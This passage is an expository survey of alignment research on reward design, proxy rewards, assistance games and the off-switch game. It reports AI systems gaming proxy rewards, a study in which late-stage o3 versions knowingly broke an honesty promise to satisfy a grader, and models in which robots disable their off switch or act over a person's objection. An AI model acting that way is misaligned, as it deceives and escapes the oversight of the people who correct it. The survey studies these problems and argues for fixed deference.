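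A robot that doesn't know whether a cell holds gold could ask. In *Active Inverse Reward Design*, Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018) had the robot offer the designer a small set of reward functions and ask which was best. In their example, Alice adjusts the reward for a flight-shopping program until it picks the $7 nonstop flight she wants. She would also pay $3 to avoid an overnight flight, but she never notices that she left this out of the reward, because the program never picked a bad overnight flight in training. Ordinary inverse reward design learns only that the $7 flight was the best one available. So the program asks her to choose between two reward functions, one that would buy an $8 daytime flight and one that would buy a $6 overnight flight. She wouldn't have picked either flight, but her answer shows that she dislikes flying overnight.

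The program chooses the question from which it expects to learn most, much as Sadigh's car chose its probes. It also avoids questions that Alice would answer nearly at random. In tests with simulated designers, as few as five answers to small questions, even randomly chosen ones, led to better behaviour in new environments than ordinary inverse reward design. Mindermann and colleagues had not tested the method with real designers. They acknowledge that it can't learn the weight of a feature that is missing from the training environment, so it doesn't solve the lava problem.

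*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018) uses the same mathematics to make the designer's job easier. Designers usually look for one reward function that works in every training environment, but a change that fixes the robot's behavior in one environment often breaks it in another. The paper's method lets them write a separate reward for each environment. The robot treats each one as evidence about a single true reward and multiplies their likelihoods together.

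They tested this with 30 people on grid maps and 60 people on a simulated robot arm that had to move around a person, a vase and a table. Across the two studies, writing a separate reward for each environment took 51.4% less time on average than writing one for all of them, and participants rated it 84.6% higher for ease of use. Regret, the true reward lost compared with the best possible behaviour, was 69.8% lower in new environments. Separate rewards led to less regret even when the researchers applied inverse reward design to the single reward, so the inference alone doesn't explain the gain.

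The advantage of separate rewards depended on how well the job split into parts. In further studies with five kinds of terrain, separate rewards helped when each map contained three or four kinds, but the two methods did about equally well when each map contained two or all five. The time saving was clear with five maps but not with three, seven or nine. Participants also saw the route they were supposed to produce, but a real designer has to decide what good behaviour looks like.

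This version does not make the robot cautious, because Ratner and colleagues planned with the average reward. The robot could still cross the lava.

### Proxy rewards in current systems

Much recent work keeps the distinction between proxy and true reward but no longer tries to infer what the designer meant. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, start from a base policy, which represents the kind of behaviour a designer has in mind when writing a reward. They call a reward function a proxy if it correlates with the true reward in the situations the base policy encounters, and they define reward hacking as what happens when a policy optimized for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

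In one of their simulations, a few autonomous cars help regulate traffic, and the true goal is to keep everyone's commute short. Average speed is a reasonable proxy while people drive normally. But when the cars maximized average speed, they blocked the on-ramps, so traffic on the highway sped up while drivers on the ramps waited indefinitely.

Laidlaw and colleagues proved a lower bound on how much a new policy improves on the base policy:

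gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) × (gain in proxy reward − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

Each gain is measured in standard deviations of the corresponding reward under the base policy, and r is the correlation between the two rewards. The χ² (chi-squared) divergence measures how much the new policy's states and actions differ from those of the base policy. Suppose r is 0.8 and the proxy reward rises by 1 standard deviation. If χ² is 1, the true reward must rise by at least 0.5 standard deviations. If χ² is 4, the lower bound is −0.25, so the true reward may have fallen.

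The formula suggests training on the proxy with a penalty for moving away from the states and actions of the base policy. Chatbot developers already use a similar penalty, based on a measure called KL divergence, but it compares only the choice of action at each step. Small changes in action can add up. In a diabetes treatment simulation, a policy that usually gave slightly less insulin than the base policy left patients with glucose levels far outside the healthy range.

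The table gives the true reward each kind of training achieved, and higher is better. Traffic and glucose rewards are in thousands. For the chatbot, a larger reward model stood in for the true reward, and the two ways of comparing policies are equivalent.

| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 |
| Proxy alone | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 |
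| Proxy with KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 |
| Proxy with χ² penalty on states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 16.94 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | not tested |

These results use the penalty strength that worked best in each case, and a designer who can't measure the true reward couldn't choose it that way. But the χ² penalty worked well over a wider range of strengths. Like worst-case planning, the penalty discourages a robot from exploring unfamiliar cells, whether they hold lava or gold, because the bound holds only for policies that stay within the situations the base policy can reach.

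Other researchers have built on inverse reward design or found different ways to limit reward hacking. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) cites inverse reward design as earlier work, but trains a policy against a set of proxies that correlate well enough with the true reward. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) has the agent learn less from situations where its reward is probably wrong. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), a person compares the behaviour the proxy produces with a reference policy's, and the method corrects the proxy only where it gave too much reward.

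The designer may now be a language model rather than a person. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares methods in which a language model writes the reward functions. In a study with two people, some of the resulting policies scored highly through unnatural or harmful behaviour. Inverse reward design would need a new model of designer error for this case, because a language model's mistakes may be nothing like Alice's.

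A prompt to a language model can serve as the proxy. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) treats a prompt as an incomplete version of what the user wants, and counts an agent as hacking the prompt if it follows the wording but violates the user's intent.

An agent may also understand that its reward is only a proxy and pursue it anyway. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues tested this on versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. They trained copies of each version on invented documents about its grader, the automated process that scores its answers. Some copies learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and others learned the reverse. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could complete only by breaking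 a promise to be honest.

A version from late in training broke the promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The late version's written reasoning often showed that it was knowingly choosing between the two.

The robot in *Inverse Reward Design* pursues the true reward because its builders programmed it to. Reinforcement learning on a proxy reward gives a language model no such goal, even if the model can infer what its developers want. Højmark and colleagues doubt that a wider range of training tasks would solve this, because a model that correctly predicts what the grader wants can score just as well on those tasks as one that shares the developers' aims.

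## Learning from people and accepting correction

In her essay, Dragan says a robot should ask people what they want and accept correction when they step in. She and her colleagues at CHAI used mathematical models to work out when a robot would do this.

### A game in which only the person knows the reward

In the driving game, the car and the other driver each had their own reward. In an assistance game, the person and the robot share one reward, which is the person's. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) introduced this game under the name in its title. Both players see the state s, each chooses an action, and both receive R(s, a_H, a_R; θ). The person knows θ, which encodes what they want. The robot starts with only a probability for each possible θ.

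The robot's goal is to serve the person's reward rather than copy it. A robot that watches someone make coffee every morning should learn to bring them coffee, not to want coffee for itself.

Someone who makes coffee efficiently, as if the robot weren't there, teaches it poorly because they never show it where the spare beans are. In an assistance game, the person has a reason to teach, because the robot's later actions also count towards the person's reward.

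Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with office supplies. A person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple. The robot watches, then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ. Suppose θ is 0.49, so the person slightly prefers staples.

| Person makes | Worth | Robot then makes | Worth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.90 | 46.92 |
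| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.00 | 51.00 |

Someone working alone would do better to make two staples, but that choice makes the robot overestimate how much they prefer staples. A person who makes one of each instead gives up 0.02 on their own turn and gains 4.10 on the robot's. When both play as well as possible, the person makes one of each whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55.

The researchers also compared the two kinds of demonstration in simulation, on a grid with several areas of high reward. An expert demonstration went straight to the best area and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest. An instructive demonstration visited other good areas on the way. Across 500 randomly drawn reward functions, robots taught with instructive demonstrations lost significantly less reward afterwards. However, the simulated teacher knew exactly how the robot learned,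 which a real teacher would have to guess.

Computing the best strategies is hard. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the robot needs to track only the current state and its belief about θ, which shrinks the problem exponentially. According to *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), planning is still too slow to do while the robot is working. That paper gives a fast method that is exact when a single step can settle the robot's uncertainty. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) covers repeated interactions, in which person and assistant each learn their own side of the game. It gives efficient algorithms with a guarantee measured against 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible reward. Over T rounds, the total shortfall from that benchmark grows roughly as T^(3/4), or as √T if the person and assistant agree on a code beforehand.

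Most assistance games that researchers have solved are tiny. *AssistanceZero* (2025) describes earlier ones as having around ten or fewer possible reward parameters, small two-dimensional grids and unrealistic goals such as collecting lemons. It presents a method intended for larger games and tests it in Minecraft, a video game in which players build things out of blocks.

### One formula for many kinds of evidence

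People give robots more than demonstrations. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat every kind of feedback as a choice from a set of options, even when nobody has listed the options. The robot then needs to know what else the person could have done, and what robot behaviour each option stands for. With r for the reward function and ψ (psi) for the rule that turns an option into behaviour, the probability of choosing option c is

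P(c | r) = exp(β × r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β × r(ψ(c′))), summed over all the options c′

This is the noisily rational model with a wider idea of what counts as a choice.

| What the person does | What they could have done instead | Behaviour the choice stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Picks one of two routes | Pick the other | The chosen route |
| Demonstrates a route | Demonstrate any other | The demonstrated route |
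| Pushes the robot's arm | Push it differently | The planned motion, bent smoothly to fit the push |
| Says "avoid the rug" | Give another instruction | Any route that stays off the rug |
| Writes a reward function | Write another | What the robot does in training with that reward |
| Switches the robot off | Leave it running | The motion so far, then standing still |

Suppose a robot is about to cross a rug and assigns a probability of 0.5 to its owner minding. Crossing is worth −2 if she minds and +2 if she doesn't, and stopping is worth 0. With β = 1, she would switch the robot off with probability 0.88 if she minds and 0.12 if she doesn't. If she switches it off, the robot's probability that she minds rises to 0.88. If she later picks a route around the rug over one across it, with the same stakes, the robot multiplies the two likelihoods together and the probability rises to 0.98. A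 robot that treated being switched off as a mere interruption would try to cross the rug again the next day.

The formula also keeps the robot from taking orders too literally. A robot told not to go into the water could comply by never moving, but a person who wanted it to stay still would have said so. Even an untouched carpet is evidence of what people want. If they have walked around it for years, the robot should probably do the same.

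Jeon and colleagues also had the robot choose which kind of feedback to ask for. In their test environments, demonstrations were the most informative at first, when the robot knew little, and comparisons were better later for fine-tuning. The method's weakness is that the robot has to guess which options a person considered before pushing its arm. If it guesses wrong, it may infer a worse reward than a designer would have written by hand.

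### The off switch

A robot can learn from being switched off only if it leaves the off switch working. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues studied when a robot would do so. The robot can act without asking, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait for the person to allow it or press the switch.

Suppose the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. A person who always judges correctly allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so waiting for their decision is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that waiting for such a person is never worse than acting at once or switching off, whatever the robot believes, and is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be good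 or bad.

The robot waits because the person's decision gives it information about whether the action is good. If lightning hit the switch half the time, whether or not the action was good, waiting would be worth only 1 and the robot would do better to disable the switch.

People fall somewhere between perfect judges and lightning. If the person errs with probability p, waiting is worth

0.6 × (1 − p) × 10 − 0.4 × p × 10 = 6 − 10p

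The robot should therefore act alone once p exceeds 0.4. If it is 95% sure that the action is good, acting is worth 9 and waiting is worth 9.5 − 10p, so it should act once p exceeds 0.05. A robot that is certain gets 10 by acting and 10 − 10p by waiting, so waiting lowers its payoff unless the person judges perfectly, in which case the two are equal.

For a robot whose belief about the action's value is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the paper gives a general version:

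gain from waiting = σ² × (average slope of approval) − |μ| × P(person overrules the robot)

The slope of approval is how quickly the person's probability of allowing the action rises with the action's value. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how well the person's decisions track what is good for them. The second term is what the robot would lose if the person overruled it at random. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the account to any belief and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on five statistics.

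Sometimes a robot should not defer to a person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a car driving an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child an off switch. A designer also can't make a robot safe simply by making it uncertain about everything, because it would then fail to identify actions worth proposing. This problem gets worse as the number of possible actions grows. In addition, the robot in the model can learn about the person's wishes only by deferring. If it had another source of information, it might disable the switch, learn what it needed to know, and then decide for itself.

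### When deference fails

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares a robot that follows every order with one that infers the person's preferences from the orders and acts on those preferences. If the person sometimes gives bad orders, the second robot can get better results for them, but only by disobeying some of the time.

That advantage depends on the robot knowing what people might care about. In simulations, a robot missing some relevant features disobeyed too often and could do worse than a blindly obedient one. A robot with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than it needed to but still did better than the obedient one. Milli and colleagues conclude that builders should include too many features rather than too few, and that for now robots should err towards obedience.

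They also propose a way for a robot to notice that its model is missing something. Almost any single order makes sense under some reward function, so a robot that picks the best-fitting reward function should nearly always agree with the first order it hears. The robot obeys its first ten orders regardless, and checks whether it would have followed each one if that order had come first. If it often would not have, its model probably lacks a feature, and it should keep obeying.

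In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017), a paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Ryan Carey argues that a check like this can't catch every mistake. He describes a game in which an action is worth either 2 or −50 to the person, with equal probability. One robot in ten has a sign error in its code and scores the −50 as +54, so it calculates that the action is worth at least 2 whatever the person wants. It goes ahead even in the −50 case, when the person orders it to shut down, because orders can't correct a robot that interprets them with a faulty reward function. Averaged over all games, the person loses 2.5 to such cases, which is more than they could ever gain from the game.

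Carey then hard-codes the robot to shut down when told to, which makes the game worth playing again unless the robot can find a route on which it never receives the order. He would like the shutdown module to be small enough for programmers to verify separately, and the robot to have no reason to avoid or remove it. He thinks assistance games could describe such a system, but he doesn't supply one.

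Even a robot that makes no errors and works for a perfectly rational person may bypass its off switch if the two know different things. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) give the example of an assistant with code for deleting files. The person knows which of two operating system versions the computer runs, and the assistant knows which version the code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely.

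| Operating system | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Old | +3 | −5 |
| New | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person can't tell which code it has. The person's best policy is then to refuse on the old system and agree on the new one, which is worth (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The pair do better if the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code. That is worth (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75, and no other policy does as well.

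If the person knows everything the assistant knows, always deferring is among the best policies. But Garber and colleagues prove that telling the person more can make the assistant defer less, and so can letting the two exchange a limited number of messages. Better information makes new plans possible, and in some of the best ones the assistant acts alone.

The philosopher Sven Neth raises a different problem in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (2025). A robot called Rob is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob treats every value the hotel could have for her, from −10 to 90, as equally likely, so booking without asking has an expected value of 40. Asking first has an expected value of 40.5 if her answer always reflects what she wants. If her answer is misleading with probability ε, because she misspeaks, lies or deceives herself, the expected value of asking falls to 40.5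 − 41ε. This is below 40 once ε passes about 1.2%, so Rob then books without asking.

Rob could still listen to Alice and then book the hotel over her objection. Neth uses this to distinguish learning from deferring. Information is useful to Rob only because he can decide what to do with it, and deferring takes that decision away. Whether Rob defers depends on his prior belief about what Alice wants, and a good prior may be as hard to write down as a good reward function. Not every robot will value information, either. Some decision rules that give extra weight to the worst case lead an agent to refuse free information, and a builder might choose such a rule out of caution.

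In the hotel example, asking is worth 39.68 at ε = 2%, so a robot forced to ask would lose only 0.32 by its own estimate. If its prior is badly wrong, asking could prevent a much larger loss for Alice. This is an argument for making deference a fixed requirement, as Carey proposes, instead of leaving the robot to work out each time whether deferring is worthwhile.

### When the model of people is wrong

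In the noisily rational model, choices alone can't separate how much someone cares from how carefully they choose. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that the problem is much worse. They describe a person as a reward function plus a planner that turns the reward into behaviour. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward.

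Suppose a man takes an umbrella whenever it rains. He may plan well and want to stay dry. He may want to get wet and always choose the worst way to do it. Or he may be someone who would carry an umbrella in the rain whatever he wanted. All three explanations predict the same behaviour, so we can't tell which is right by watching him for longer.

Scientists usually settle such ties by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces each explanation. Flipping the sign of both the reward and the planner makes the program almost no longer, so the explanation that the man wants to get wet is about as simple as the explanation that he wants to stay dry. The explanation that he has no relevant wants is simpler than either. A robot therefore needs assumptions about people that it cannot get from observing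 them. People make such assumptions about one another all the time, and they often agree about who is being irrational.

These assumptions can be useful without being exact. *Human irrationality* (2021) reports that a robot that wrongly assumed noisy rationality did very badly at inferring rewards, both in random test problems and in simulated driving. The robot often did much better when it knew the kind of irrationality, such as short-sightedness, even if it had the degree wrong. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) identified conditions under which the error in the inferred reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the model of the person. Under those conditions, more accurate models of people lead to better-aligned robots. Armstrong and Mindermann's result doesn't contradict this, because it assumes nothing about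 the planner.

A robot can also predict a person's behaviour well and still misjudge what that person wants from it. For *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018) recorded 15 students driving in a simulator. In a later session, the students rode in four simulated autonomous cars: an aggressive one, a defensive one, one that copied another participant's driving, and one that copied their own. The researchers changed the scenery and didn't tell the students which car was which.

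The students preferred a car that drove significantly more defensively than they did (p = .0121). They also tended to prefer whichever style they thought was their own (r = 0.86), but that style had little to do with how they actually drove. A car that learned from their demonstrations would have been too aggressive for them. Asking them what they wanted might not have helped either, since they could have sincerely answered "drive like me". Letting them try several cars and compare them did reveal what they wanted. The size of the gap may be different on a real road, because the sample was small, most of the students were under 25, and nobody can get hurt in a simulator.

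### Whose values count

An assistance game involves one person. Dragan leaves it to society to decide how a robot should weigh several people's values, and asks researchers only for the tools. Even building the tools is difficult. In *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) point out that impossibility theorems about voting apply to a robot that serves several people, who may therefore have reason to mislead it.

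Suppose a household robot picks the film with the highest total value to two people. Ann values a thriller at 6 and a comedy at 5, while Ben values the thriller at 0 and the comedy at 3. The comedy wins by 8 to 6. If Ann claims that the thriller is worth 10 to her, it wins by 10 to 8, so she gets the film she prefers and Ben is worse off.

Fickinger and colleagues studied a version in which people show their preferences by making choices they have to live with, before the robot acts to maximize the sum of everyone's payoffs. Someone who wants to mislead the robot must then choose things they like less, which makes lying less attractive. This doesn't settle whether the sum is the right thing to maximize, and it doesn't help the pedestrian in Dragan's essay, who is affected by the car but has no chance to show it their preferences.

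Designers and users can conflict too. Jeon and colleagues note that a robot that adapts to its user takes control away from its designer. They think this may be fine for a home robot, but that the designer of an autonomous car might need to fix some constraints in advance.

OpenAI draws a similar line for its language models. Under the Model Spec, its public description of how they should behave, the models have been expected since October 2026 to serve what people value, and to treat instructions as ordinarily the clearest signal of that. This is close to the assistance game's view of an order as evidence. But whatever the models infer about a user's wishes, they must stay within firm boundaries that OpenAI sets and under human oversight. On paper, then, a model is required to accept correction rather than deciding for itself whether to. OpenAI has to train this requirement into the model,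 so no programmer can verify it by reading a few lines of code, as one could with Carey's shutdown module.
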